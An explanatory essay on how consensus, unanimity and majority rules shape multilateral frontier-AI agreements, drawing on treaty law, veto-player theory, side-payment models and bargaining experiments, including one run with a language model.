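# Consensus and unanimity rules in multilateral frontier-AI agreements

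## Voting rules and the points at which a state can block a treaty

A multilateral agreement is a text that several governments negotiate and undertake to follow. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is a fairly new subject for such agreements. A few companies in a few countries build these models. Governments might agree to test them before release, warn one another of serious incidents, cap the computing power used for training, or share access to the results. To reach any such agreement, negotiators need a decision rule, which sets how many of them must agree and what counts as agreeing. The rule determines which states can block a text, but whether a state wants to block it depends on what that state stands to gain or lose.

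### The decision rules

Strict unanimity requires every member to vote for a decision, while consensus requires only that no member formally object. A state that dislikes an agreement but stays silent therefore allows it to pass by consensus, though its silence would block the agreement under strict unanimity. Writers sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, but *Consensus and Diversity in the World Trade Organization*, a legal essay, distinguishes them.

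Some institutions use the word "unanimity" more loosely. The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the 27 member states meet, decides by unanimity on subjects including foreign policy, new members and the harmonisation of indirect taxes. Each state can veto these decisions, but an abstention does not block them, according to the Council's *Unanimity*. In that respect, the Council's unanimity works much like consensus.

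The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the usual example of consensus in the strict sense. *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) explains that a decision stands if no member present at the meeting formally objects, so any of the 166 members can block one. The WTO's founding treaty allows a vote when consensus fails, but members have used that option only a few times in 30 years, including in the mid-1990s to admit Ecuador.

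At the UN General Assembly, by contrast, consensus means adopting a text without a vote. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains that a single state breaks consensus by asking for a vote. The Assembly can then go ahead and vote. A lone objector therefore has less power in the Assembly, where it will probably be outvoted, than in the WTO, where its objection usually blocks the proposal.

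When the Assembly votes, it decides most questions by a simple majority. The United Nations' *About the General Assembly* lists the important questions that need a two-thirds majority, such as peace and security, the admission of members and the budget. According to a United Nations legal opinion, both majorities count only members present and voting. A resolution that needs a simple majority can therefore pass with 60 votes in favour and 50 against if the other 83 of the 193 members abstain.

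A qualified majority is a threshold above half, counted in states, population, shares or a mixture of these. The EU Council uses one for about 80% of its legislative work. According to the Council of the European Union's *How does the Council vote?*, a measure needs the votes of at least 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. These two requirements prevent either 15 small states or a few large ones from passing a measure alone.

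Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, ties votes to each member's financial contribution. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025) puts the US share at 16.49%. Major IMF policy decisions need 85% of the vote. The other 190 members together hold 83.51%, so the United States can block these decisions alone, even though the rule gives no member an explicit veto.

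### Four points at which a state can block

A treaty passes through several stages, and a state may be powerless at one and decisive at another.

A state can first block a treaty when negotiators adopt the text, settling its final wording. Article 9 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out general rules for treaties, generally requires the consent of all the states that took part in drawing up the text. At an international conference, however, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

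The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the expert draft behind the convention, gives the reasons. Unanimity had once been the general practice, but conferences had grown and majority votes had become normal, so the Commission thought it unrealistic to keep unanimity as the default for large gatherings. *Voting Procedures in United Nations Conferences for the Codification of International Law* (published online 2017) traces this slow shift from the Hague Peace Conferences of 1899 and 1907, which settled for near-unanimity, to a codification conference of 1930 that moved closer to two-thirds. Some members of the Commission wanted a conference to be able to choose its voting rule by simple majority. Others objected that a bare majority could then choose to adopt treaties by bare majority and override a large minority. The Commission addressed this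 objection by requiring a two-thirds vote to choose the rule.

The draft required two-thirds of the states participating in the conference, but the treaty's final article requires two-thirds of those present and voting, which can change whether a text is adopted. Suppose 150 states attend, 90 vote for a text, 40 vote against and 20 abstain. On the usual reading of the final article, abstainers do not count as voting, so the text needs 87 votes and passes. It would have failed under the draft, which required 100.

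Under Article 9, the voting rule also depends on the forum. If five governments draft an AI treaty among themselves, all five must consent by default. A large diplomatic conference starts with a two-thirds majority rule, though it can adopt consensus if two-thirds prefer it. If an existing organisation drafts the treaty, the International Law Commission noted, the voting rule of the relevant organ applies.

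A state that votes to adopt a treaty's text does not thereby agree to be bound by it, as the Commission stressed. It must separately consent to be bound, usually by signing or ratifying the treaty. Where a treaty requires ratification, signature alone is not enough, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency. A signatory must still refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it can decline to ratify.

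A majority vote does not bind a state that stays out of the treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent, and an obligation requires that state's express acceptance in writing. The scholarly commentary *Article 34* bases the rule on the sovereignty and independence of states. The one narrow exception is that a treaty rule can bind outsiders if it becomes customary international law. In the example above, none of the 40 opponents or 90 supporters has obligations under the new treaty until it consents.

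A state's consent often also requires approval from its national legislature, so a decision can pass internationally and then stall at home. The IMF's Board of Governors approved an increase in members' quotas in 2023, but the United States needs authorisation from Congress to take part. As of December 2025 Congress had not given it, and the Congressional Research Service reported that the increase could not go ahead without US participation.

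The third point at which a state can block a treaty is its entry into force. A treaty takes effect when its terms provide, for instance after a set number of ratifications. If the treaty sets no such condition and the negotiating states have not agreed on one, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires all of them to consent to be bound before it takes effect, so each has a veto. Drafters can also give particular states a veto by requiring their ratification, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does. A low ratification threshold avoids these vetoes, but the treaty may then take effect without the states that matter most to it.

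The last point is amendment. Under the convention's default rule, a party that declines an amendment is not bound by it but cannot stop it from binding those that accept. The old version continues to govern relations between a state that accepted the change and one that refused. A treaty can set its own rule instead, and the WTO's is far stricter. In February 2024, 126 members asked to add a finished agreement on investment facilitation to the annex for agreements that bind only their parties. Additions to that annex require consensus, and India refused, although the agreement would have imposed no obligations on it. Van den Bossche records that the block still held a year later, by which time South Africa and Türkiye had joined India.

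Amendment rules may matter more for AI than for most subjects because the technical definitions become outdated. GCSP's opinion piece *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that rules or proposals in several countries converge on a training threshold of roughly 10²⁶ computing operations for identifying frontier models. It also reports a proposal to use such a threshold internationally, on condition that governments review it as algorithms improve. If the threshold is written into the body of a treaty, states get a new chance to block each revision.

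### Who has what at stake in frontier AI

Formal rules treat states alike or weight them by an agreed measure, but the stakes in frontier AI are distributed differently. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, places the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, according to a report by The Next Web (2026) on Stanford University's AI Index. China's count had doubled in a year. The gap in quality is smaller. The leading US model, from Anthropic, was 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

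The gap in hardware is much wider. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's performance in GPU clusters, the large groups of chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15%. Epoch AI also estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, so American influence extends to data centers in other countries.

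The key holders are different further up the supply chain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and that the American company Nvidia accounts for over 60% of total AI computing power. Chipmakers depend on specialised equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and American and Japanese firms make much of the other machinery.

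Burdens and risks fall on different groups of states. A limit on training or a duty to admit inspectors would mainly affect the United States and China, where the developers are. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It concludes that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries at present.

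That may be somewhat too bleak. The GCSP piece cites a June 2026 US executive order for a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. It also cites US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement in May that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists. But neither step involves binding limits or foreign inspectors, so both fit the institute's account of what the two powers resist.

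Most other states have no frontier developer to protect, but they share the dangers, since an engineered pathogen or an automated cyberattack could spread beyond the country that built the model. Even so, they do not necessarily favor strict rules. According to Chatham House, many governments in the Global South care most about access to models, data and computing power. Middle powers worry about losing access to the technology if they press for tight governance. The groups may also shift, since Stanford HAI reports that more governments are pursuing their own AI capacity.

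### Formal and practical vetoes

Given these stakes and the voting rules, a state can have two kinds of blocking power. A formal veto is a right under the rules to stop a decision. A pivotal state, one without whose participation an agreement would achieve little, has a practical veto whether or not the rules give it a formal one.

Suppose the text before the conference of 150 states caps the computing power for training a model, and the United States and China are among the 40 that vote no. The text passes, the 90 supporters ratify it, and the treaty enters into force without those two countries. Roughly nine-tenths of the relevant computing capacity lies in them, according to Epoch AI's 2025 figures, so the cap does very little even though neither had a formal veto.

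Now suppose the conference works by consensus, both powers accept the cap, and a state with no AI developer objects. The objection blocks the text at that conference, but the other states can draft the same terms elsewhere as an agreement that binds only those that sign it. They lose little if the objecting state stays out. Changing forums can thus get around a formal veto, though it takes time and sacrifices some legitimacy. If a pivotal state refuses to join, however, its computing power remains outside the agreement wherever the text is drafted.

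Which states are pivotal depends on the agreement's purpose. Controls on chip supply would need Taiwan and the Netherlands, neither of which is among the leading builders of models. Taiwan is a WTO member under another name, but it has no seat at the United Nations and would probably have no vote at a conference held there. An agreement to report cyberattacks, by contrast, could be somewhat useful to almost any group of governments.

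### The case for unanimity and the complaint against it

The older of the two classic arguments for requiring everyone's agreement is that states are sovereign, so no group of them has authority to impose a decision on another. The consent rule already protects much of this sovereignty in treaty-making, since an outvoted state can decline to join. Sovereignty is more at risk inside a standing organisation, where membership may commit a state in advance to decisions it later opposes.

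The other argument is protection from exploitation. A majority may impose burdens on a minority or keep the gains for itself, and even a state that refuses to join may suffer if, say, the members restrict its access to chips. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) cites the legal scholars Posner and Sykes on the trade-off. As the required majority rises, decisions become harder to reach, but exploitation does less harm because fewer states can be outvoted. Forethought calls its survey a rough note and drew partly on conversations with language models, but this trade-off is standard. At the WTO, the African, Caribbean and Pacific states argue from experience that consensus protects the smallest and poorest members from the power of larger ones.

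Critics have long complained that unanimity and consensus produce delay and weak texts. One holdout can postpone a decision indefinitely, sometimes over an unrelated grievance, and negotiators who need everyone's agreement may remove whatever anyone dislikes. According to Van den Bossche, by April 2025 the United States had blocked 86 proposals to start appointing judges to the WTO's appeals body, the last of which was made on behalf of 130 members. Chatham House sees a danger that the need for consensus will also reduce UN talks on AI to the lowest common denominator.

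WTO members still disagree about the consensus rule. In 2024 a group including Singapore, Norway and The Gambia proposed a commitment to "responsible consensus", under which members would keep the rule but use it with more restraint. The African, Caribbean and Pacific states answered that the existing principle was non-negotiable. Reform proposals have continued since. South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (July 2026) sorts them into four groups by their effect on the consensus rule.

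## How veto-player analysis predicts deadlock, and how packages and payments change it

A state with a veto compares the proposed text with its fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail, and blocks the text if the fallback is better. Political scientists and economists have built several theories on this comparison to predict how much a group of states can agree to change when each has a veto, and to explain why adding issues or money to a negotiation sometimes breaks a deadlock. Most of these theories grew out of research on parliaments, committees and environmental treaties, so applying them to frontier AI involves some guesswork.

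### How veto players limit change

The standard version of veto-player analysis comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defined veto players as the individuals or groups that must agree before the status quo can change, and *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) developed the idea into a full theory. Its central concept is the winset, the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. When the winset is small, large changes are impossible, which Tsebelis calls policy stability.

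The winset tends to shrink as the number of veto players grows and as their aims move further apart. It also shrinks when a collective veto player, such as a parliament, is cohesive, because a divided body is more likely to contain a majority for some change.

Policy stability can preserve bad policies as well as good ones. Tsebelis expects countries with many veto players to keep their deficits near existing levels, whether large, as in Italy, or small, as in Switzerland. He tested the theory on laws about working time and working conditions in parliamentary democracies. Countries with many veto players passed more laws overall than countries with few, but fewer significant ones.

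This evidence supports the basic prediction, though only for national politics, where laws also bind the people who opposed them.

### A worked example

Suppose four states are negotiating how strictly developers must test frontier models before release. Strictness runs from 0 to 10, and the status quo is 2. State 3, State 5, State 7 and State 9 are named for their ideal levels. Each accepts any rule closer to its ideal than the status quo is.

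| State | Accepts if the status quo is 2 | Accepts if the status quo is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| State 3 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 6 |
| State 5 | 2 to 8 | 0 to 10 |
| State 7 | 2 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| State 9 | 2 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

State 3 will not accept a rule above 4, because 4 is as far above its ideal as the status quo is below it. Under unanimity, the four states can agree only on rules between 2 and 4, even though three of them want at least 5. If three votes out of four are enough, the other three can outvote State 3 and adopt a rule as high as 8, the highest State 5 will accept.

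A worse fallback also widens the range. If the existing rule is about to lapse, failure to agree would leave strictness at 0. State 3 still wants 3, but it now accepts anything up to 6, and so do the others. The range under unanimity therefore grows from 2 points to 6. But if State 3 expects the old rule to survive, it will still reject everything above 4, however worried the other three are.

The agenda setter, or whoever decides which text the others vote on, can choose the point in the range that it likes best. With a status quo of 2 and unanimity, State 3 would propose 3 and State 9 would propose a rule just below 4, so it hardly matters which of them writes the draft. State 9 can propose almost 6 if the status quo is 0, or almost 8 if the status quo is 2 but three votes are enough. Tsebelis concludes more generally that control of the agenda matters more when the winset is larger.

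Adding a veto player does not always make agreement harder. If a fifth state with an ideal of 6 joins the talks, the range under unanimity stays at 2 to 4, because the newcomer accepts everything that State 3 accepts. Tsebelis calls this the absorption rule. A fifth state with an ideal of 2 would instead reject every change, leaving the group with no options. Counting vetoes can therefore mislead, because a hundred like-minded governments may agree more easily than three with distant aims.

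### The least enthusiastic state

State 3 sets the limit in the example. The political scientist Arild Underdal formulated this pattern as the "law of the least ambitious program" in a 1980 study of fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. According to Hovi and Sprinz's *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), the law applies if an agreement needs all significant parties and they judge it only on its own merits. Collective action will then go no further than the least enthusiastic party accepts.

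Underdal assumed that states act rationally and care only about their own gains, not about what others get. He recognised that arguments, pressure or side-payments could sometimes move a reluctant party. He later narrowed the law to pivotal parties. Hovi and Sprinz point out that even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force after the United States repudiated it.

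The law assumes a unanimity rule, and the data Hovi and Sprinz cite on environmental regimes suggest that this is often realistic. Unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal decision rules, but 79% of the rules members used in practice. Negotiators apparently often seek general agreement even where they could vote.

However, unanimity favours the least ambitious state only until a rule is in place. Suppose the four states adopt a rule of 3.5. State 3 would like to loosen it to 3, but any of the others can veto that. Hovi and Sprinz cite the UN's economic sanctions on Iraq in 1990. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members could have vetoed the sanctions at the start. Lifting them took nine of 15 votes and no veto, so any permanent member could later keep them in place.

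A cautious government may therefore resist a rule it likes now because it fears being unable to change it later. A right to withdraw reduces this risk. An expiry date does too, but it gives the most reluctant state a new veto whenever the rule comes up for renewal.

The order of voting can matter too. If the status quo is 0, as in the earlier case, and there are two drafts, one at 3 and one at 5, all four states prefer either draft to 0. If they vote on 5 first, State 3 can veto it, knowing that the draft at 3 comes next and will pass. If they vote on 3 first, State 5 can veto it, because State 3 will then accept the more ambitious draft at 5 to avoid ending up with 0, unless State 3 can credibly threaten to reject both.

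### How the odds change with numbers

Unanimity looks very difficult to reach in large groups, even when each state is likely to accept. Suppose each state accepts a text with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all n states accept is then 0.95^n, which is 36% for 20 states and 0.14%, or about one in 700, for 128 states. Even if each state's probability rises to 0.99, the chance that all 128 accept is only 28%.

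Real states do not decide independently. Allies coordinate, regional groups negotiate together, and small governments often follow larger ones. If the 128 states voted as ten blocs, each with a 95% chance of accepting, the text would have a 60% chance of passing. Negotiators also rewrite a text until likely objectors can accept it.

Under consensus, a government can also let through a text it dislikes. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models this choice to stand aside and finds that the member least willing to let a text pass still limits what can be agreed. The calculation is therefore a poor forecast, but it shows what happens when a negotiation includes many states with unrelated objections.

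### What unanimity protects and what it costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) which decision rule a rational person would choose for a group. They divided the costs of a rule into two parts. External costs are the losses a member expects from decisions others make against its wishes. Decision costs are the time and effort members spend reaching agreement.

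In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that external costs fall to zero under unanimity, since nobody will accept a loss they can veto. But decision costs are also highest under unanimity, so the rule with the lowest total cost will often require less than everyone's consent.

In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock explain why decision costs rise steeply near unanimity. Members hide how much they stand to gain so that they can secure a larger share. When everyone must agree, each member's consent is worth the whole gain from the agreement, because any member can block it. The others can replace a stubborn member with a more willing one only if the rule requires less than unanimity.

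Their example is a town where 20% of nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. The applicant needs the consent of the other 80%, which is much easier to get than unanimous consent because no single owner can demand payment by threatening to block the exception.

Buchanan and Tullock's case for unanimity is weaker where inaction also does harm. A veto protects a state from the group's decisions, but not from a dangerous model that another country has failed to regulate. They recognise the general point in *The Rule of Unanimity*, where they treat a failure to act together as a failure to remove an external cost.

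### Why unanimity may be the only rule that sovereign states obey

Most international organisations have no outside power to enforce their decisions. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, therefore drop the assumption in most theories of voting that the losers comply.

An example with ten states shows how their model works. The states are considering a joint measure that gives each of them a benefit of 1, but only if all ten carry it out. Carrying it out costs a supporter 0.5 and an opponent 2, so each supporter gains 0.5 and each opponent loses 1. With seven supporters, the gains add up to 3.5 and the losses to 3, so the measure is worthwhile for the group. With six supporters, the gains are 3 and the losses 4, so the group is worse off overall.

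If the states do not know in advance which side they will be on, they all do best under a rule that requires seven votes. In general, the ideal threshold is an opponent's loss divided by the sum of that loss and a supporter's gain. Here that is 1 divided by 1.5, or two-thirds, which rounds up to seven states out of ten.

However, an outvoted state can save 1 by ignoring the decision. In the model, a single defection ends all further cooperation, so the state weighs this saving against everything it would lose later. If future decisions are worth an average of 0.2 per round to each member, and a state values each round at a fraction *d* of the round before, future cooperation is worth 0.2 × *d* / (1 − *d*). This reaches 1 only if *d* is at least five-sixths. Below that level, outvoted states defect and the seven-vote rule fails. Unanimity still works, because it never requires a state to act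 against its own interest.

Under a compromise such as requiring nine votes out of ten, the one outvoted state would still lose 1 by complying, so it would be just as tempted to defect.

The fraction *d* is higher when governments are patient and stable, and when the organisation makes decisions often. Maggi and Morelli therefore expect majority voting in busy organisations whose members have stable governments. They also expect it where members have similar preferences, because each member then gains more from future cooperation. For organisations in between, they expect unanimity on high-stakes questions and majority voting on technical ones. The European Union's mixture of the two rules fits this prediction quite well.

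On this account, the strictest limits on frontier AI would be poor candidates for majority voting, while updates to testing methods might be better ones. But some of the model's assumptions fit frontier AI badly. In the model, states cannot predict which side of future disputes they will be on, whereas the United States and China already know that limits on training would fall mainly on them. Maggi and Morelli suggest, without working it out fully, that in such cases the best rule may give vetoes only to the more powerful members. Those members have a better fallback if cooperation ends, so the threat of losing it is weaker for them.

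The basic model also assumes that a measure fails unless everyone takes part. When Maggi and Morelli relax this assumption, they find that a group of willing states can sometimes act without the rest.

### Ratifiers at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes many international negotiations as two-level games. Leaders bargain with other governments and, at the same time, with the legislators, parties and interest groups whose support they need. Putnam quotes Robert Strauss, a US trade negotiator in the 1970s, who recalled spending as much time negotiating with Congress, industry and labour as with foreign governments.

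The United States has a particularly demanding formal requirement. Under its Constitution, two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify a treaty, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. Presidents avoid this requirement for many international commitments by making them as executive agreements.

A domestic veto can change the earlier example considerably. Suppose State 9's government needs the approval of a senate, and the deciding senator's ideal rule is 2.5. That senator accepts only rules between 2 and 3, so the range for a unanimous agreement shrinks from between 2 and 4 to between 2 and 3. The tightest limit on the other states now comes from the country whose government most wants strict rules.

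Domestic divisions can also make agreement easier. Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, the United States promised to free domestic oil prices, and Japan pledged to pursue 7% growth. Putnam found that a minority in each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, but could not get it adopted alone. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant but privately favoured the stimulus. The governments carried out almost the whole package.

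If the same logic holds for AI, foreign pressure will achieve the most in countries where some officials already want similar rules, and will probably achieve little against a government united in opposition.

### How packages and payments create agreement

The Bonn bargain worked by combining concessions on different subjects, which a single scale of strictness cannot represent. Tsebelis deliberately leaves such trades out of his theory. He argues that if a player can accept a loss today in return for getting its way on another issue later, almost any outcome becomes acceptable and systematic analysis becomes impossible. A small example can still show the effects of such trades.

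Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, each have a veto over Rule 1, which might be a limit on training frontier models. The numbers below show what each state would gain or lose under the rule compared with its fallback.

| Proposal | A | B | C | D | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | A vetoes |
| Rule 1 with payments to A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Passes |
| Issue 2 alone | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | C and D veto |
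| Rule 1 and Issue 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 | Passes |
| Issue 3 alone | 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | B vetoes |
| Rule 1, Issue 2 and Issue 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | B vetoes |

Rule 1 would benefit the group as a whole, but A blocks it because A would lose 2. If C and D make side-payments to A of 1 and 2, A gains 1 overall, and every state is better off than without the rule. The payments redistribute the total gain of 6 without changing it.

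A package deal, in which states accept or reject several issues together, can achieve the same result without cash. Suppose Issue 2 would give A and B access to computing power that C and D control. C and D would each lose 1, so they would veto it on its own. Combined with Rule 1, it leaves all four states better off. The states must vote on the two together, because A would still veto Rule 1 on its own. The total also rises to 8, because Issue 2 benefits the group as a whole.

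Adding an issue to a package can turn a supporter into a blocker. Issue 3 would lower B's payoff by 3, which is more than B gains from the rest of the package, so B would block the package if it were added. A and D might push for it anyway, since each would gain 1. D could try to win B's support for the larger package by paying B 2, but D would then finish with 2, less than the 3 it would have had without Issue 3. The group does better by dropping the issue. In real talks, dropping an issue can be hard because whoever asked for it may refuse to sign without it.

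### What defeats side-payments

A payment just above 2 would win A's consent to Rule 1. The other three states stand to gain 8 between them, so they could pay up to 8 before the rule stopped being worthwhile for them. A can hold out for any amount in between. B would gain from the rule even without a payment, but it may also threaten a veto because it can see that A's has earned money.

Holding out is especially tempting when players lose little by waiting. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig 2026) models a process in which every member must consent to a new agreement but a single member may be able to end one. The more patient the players are, and the faster they can exchange proposals, the less they lose by waiting another round for better terms. Patience therefore helps holdouts in this model, whereas in Maggi and Morelli's it helps states to respect majority votes.

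Heitzig proves that an agreement covering everyone eventually forms if players are impatient enough, if there are only three of them, or if the dispute over shares is small compared with what each player gains from full cooperation. Whether it can fail in other cases is an open question, even though the model allows unlimited payments. Real governments have limited budgets, so they have fewer ways to settle such disputes. A government that expects AI risks to grow quickly would also lose more from delay, which would weaken its position against a patient holdout.

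States can also exaggerate their objections. Suppose A claims that it would lose 5 under Rule 1, and B pretends that it would lose 3. C and D would have to pay more than 8 in total to satisfy both, but the rule is worth only 7 to them. The talks fail, although paying A just over 2 would have left everyone better off. In Maggi and Morelli's model, a state that favours a measure may likewise vote against it in the hope of compensation.

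Governments can create such reluctance through their choice of negotiator. *Do Side Payments Help?* (Harstad, 2008) shows that when payments are possible, a government has a reason to appoint a negotiator who values the project less than it does, because a reluctant negotiator gets better terms. These negotiators then approve too few projects. According to Harstad, payments may be necessary when one party would otherwise lose from the deal, but they do more harm than good when the parties are fairly similar, the project is typically valuable and there is a lot of uncertainty about it.

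States may also break their promises. C and D may stop paying once A has accepted Rule 1, or A may take the money first and then ignore the rule. Package deals have the same weakness whenever one part takes effect before another, for example if A limited its training at once but received access to computing power years later. Maggi and Morelli find that payments help states sustain majority voting, unless states care so little about the future that those owing money refuse to pay. Even enforceable offers can fail. In the laboratory experiments behind *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict*, binding payments reduced conflict, but 30% of the people who received such offers rejected them.

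Negotiators can reduce the risk by dividing the exchange into small steps. If C and D pay in instalments and A complies in stages, neither side has much to gain from cheating at any one step. This works less well for irreversible actions. Once a country has received a model's weights, for example, the supplier cannot take them back.

Payments may also fail to break a deadlock when states care about relative power. Suppose A and D are rivals, and each cares only about the difference between its own gain and the other's. After the payments in the example, A has gained 1 and D has gained 2, so A is behind and still vetoes. D can pay more to close the gap, but if the payment puts A ahead, D vetoes. At a tie of 1.5 each, neither prefers the deal to no deal. Payments can still work if the rivals also value their own gains. If each subtracts only half of the other's gain from its own, the tie is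 worth 0.75 to each.

The United States and China may well see frontier AI in these terms, since leadership in it could bring military and economic power. A cap that stopped all further training would preserve the leader's advantage, and money would be poor compensation for a rival that had hoped to catch up. The leader would object to a cap that let the follower catch up. Both should find it easier to accept measures that barely affect the balance between them, such as their planned protocol on keeping advanced models from terrorists.

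## What experiments and the Antarctic record show about unanimity

Buchanan and Tullock predicted that people bargain harder when each holds a veto. Past negotiations are a poor test of this, because groups that decide by unanimity usually differ in other ways from groups that vote by majority. In a laboratory, economists can change the voting rule and hold everything else fixed.

### Dividing money under two rules

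Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, had 48 Oxford students bargain in groups of three over £20. In each round, every member proposed a division, everyone voted on all three proposals, and a computer picked one at random to count. If that proposal failed, the sum shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half the students were in groups that needed two votes to pass a proposal, and half were in groups that needed all three. They played 15 times for money, in new groups each time.

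In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Some gap is expected because unanimity requires more votes, but individual students were also harder to satisfy under it. When offered about 30% of the current sum, roughly what they could expect in the next round if they refused, 64% of students rejected the offer under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg attribute this difference to the risk under majority rule that a student who refuses may get nothing from the next deal, a risk that a veto removes. The voting rule made no clear difference to how students responded to more generous offers.

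This experiment's rigid procedure might itself have caused some of the delay. Tremewan and Vanberg (2018), in *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, removed most of that procedure. In Vienna, 105 participants played 420 games, bargaining over €30 in each, and anyone could propose or accept a division at any moment by clicking on a diagram. A deal became final once enough players had stayed on the same point for five seconds. The sum shrank by 10% every ten seconds.

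| Result in the Vienna games | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Games that took more than ten seconds | 25% | 46% |
| Average share of the money lost to delay | 4% | 15% |
| Games that ended in an equal three-way split | 14% | 90% |
| Games in which one player got nothing | 72% | under 1% |

The average player therefore received about 32% of the original sum under majority rule and 28% under unanimity. A player who feared being left with nothing might still prefer unanimity. Players in both experiments learned to exclude someone when the rule allowed it. In Oxford, about half the majority-rule proposals in the first game were equal three-way splits, but in the last ten games 78% of proposals under that rule gave one player nothing.

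Unanimity slowed these players down and left them with less money, but it rarely prevented a deal. Only one of the 420 Vienna games ended without agreement, apparently because one player was not taking part. But all the players had equal stakes, so an equal split was an obvious solution.

Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. Contrary to their expectations, unanimity added no more delay in larger groups than in small ones. That is mildly encouraging for large conferences, although laboratory groups are much smaller.

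### Unequal fallbacks

In the experiment closest to frontier-AI negotiations, players would receive different amounts if the talks failed. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, asked groups of three to divide 100 tokens. After each failed vote, there was a one-in-three chance that the talks would end and each player would receive a fixed fallback. The fallbacks always added up to 60, so a deal was worth 40 tokens more to the group than failure.

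| Fallbacks of the three players | First proposals passed, majority | First proposals passed, unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 77% | 46% |
| 0, 20, 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 0, 0, 60 | 79% | 38% |

If proposals kept passing at the same rate in later rounds, about 91% of the majority-rule talks with fallbacks of 0, 20 and 40 would end in a deal, compared with 56% under unanimity.

Players found it harder to agree on what was fair when their fallbacks, the amounts they would get without a deal, were unequal. An equal split would give 33 tokens to a player whose fallback was 60. Under unanimity, the other players offered that player 51 on average, which was still less than the fallback, so a veto often made sense. Players with a fallback of 0 also rejected low offers, and those who cast the only vote against a proposal lost a substantial amount on average by doing so.

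In the laboratory, the player with the best fallback earned the most under unanimity, but under majority rule the other two more often left that player out. In frontier AI, the United States and China probably have the best fallbacks, since each can develop and regulate its own models without a treaty, so unanimity should help them get favourable terms. Because both are pivotal, majority rule would not weaken them as much as it weakened the player with the best fallback in the experiment, where two players could share the full 100 tokens without the third.

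Diplomats can also talk to each other, whereas the Oxford students had to bargain in silence. Miller and colleagues cite experiments by Agranov and Tergiman in which communication eliminated costly delay under unanimity. The laboratory results may therefore overstate how much delay a veto causes.

Unanimity can cause useful delay. Suppose three people can divide £12 today or £15 tomorrow, and each expects to receive £5 on average if they wait. Under majority rule, today's proposer can offer £5 to one person and keep £7, so the group settles early and loses the extra £3. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to offer £5 to both of the others and would keep only £2, so the proposer does better by waiting. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2022) tested this prediction in a laboratory, using sums that could grow over time, and the results support it.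 For frontier AI, this applies only if waiting makes an agreement more valuable, perhaps because inspection methods improve, and the risks do not grow faster than that value.

### Who writes the proposal

A veto lets a party block a bad proposal but not put a better one to the vote. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) studied this problem by having a language model play three representatives, each instructed to get the best result for its own group. One representative chose the final offer, then all three voted. If the offer failed, each group received its fallback.

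Ali first used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, in 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each game had eight possible plans, exactly one of which would benefit all three groups. Ali ran two versions of each game under each rule, for 24 final offers per rule. Under majority rule, 15 offers passed, and each left one group worse off than its fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. Unanimity protected the groups from harm, but in the other 22 cases they missed the plan that would have benefited them all, which the proposer never put to a vote.

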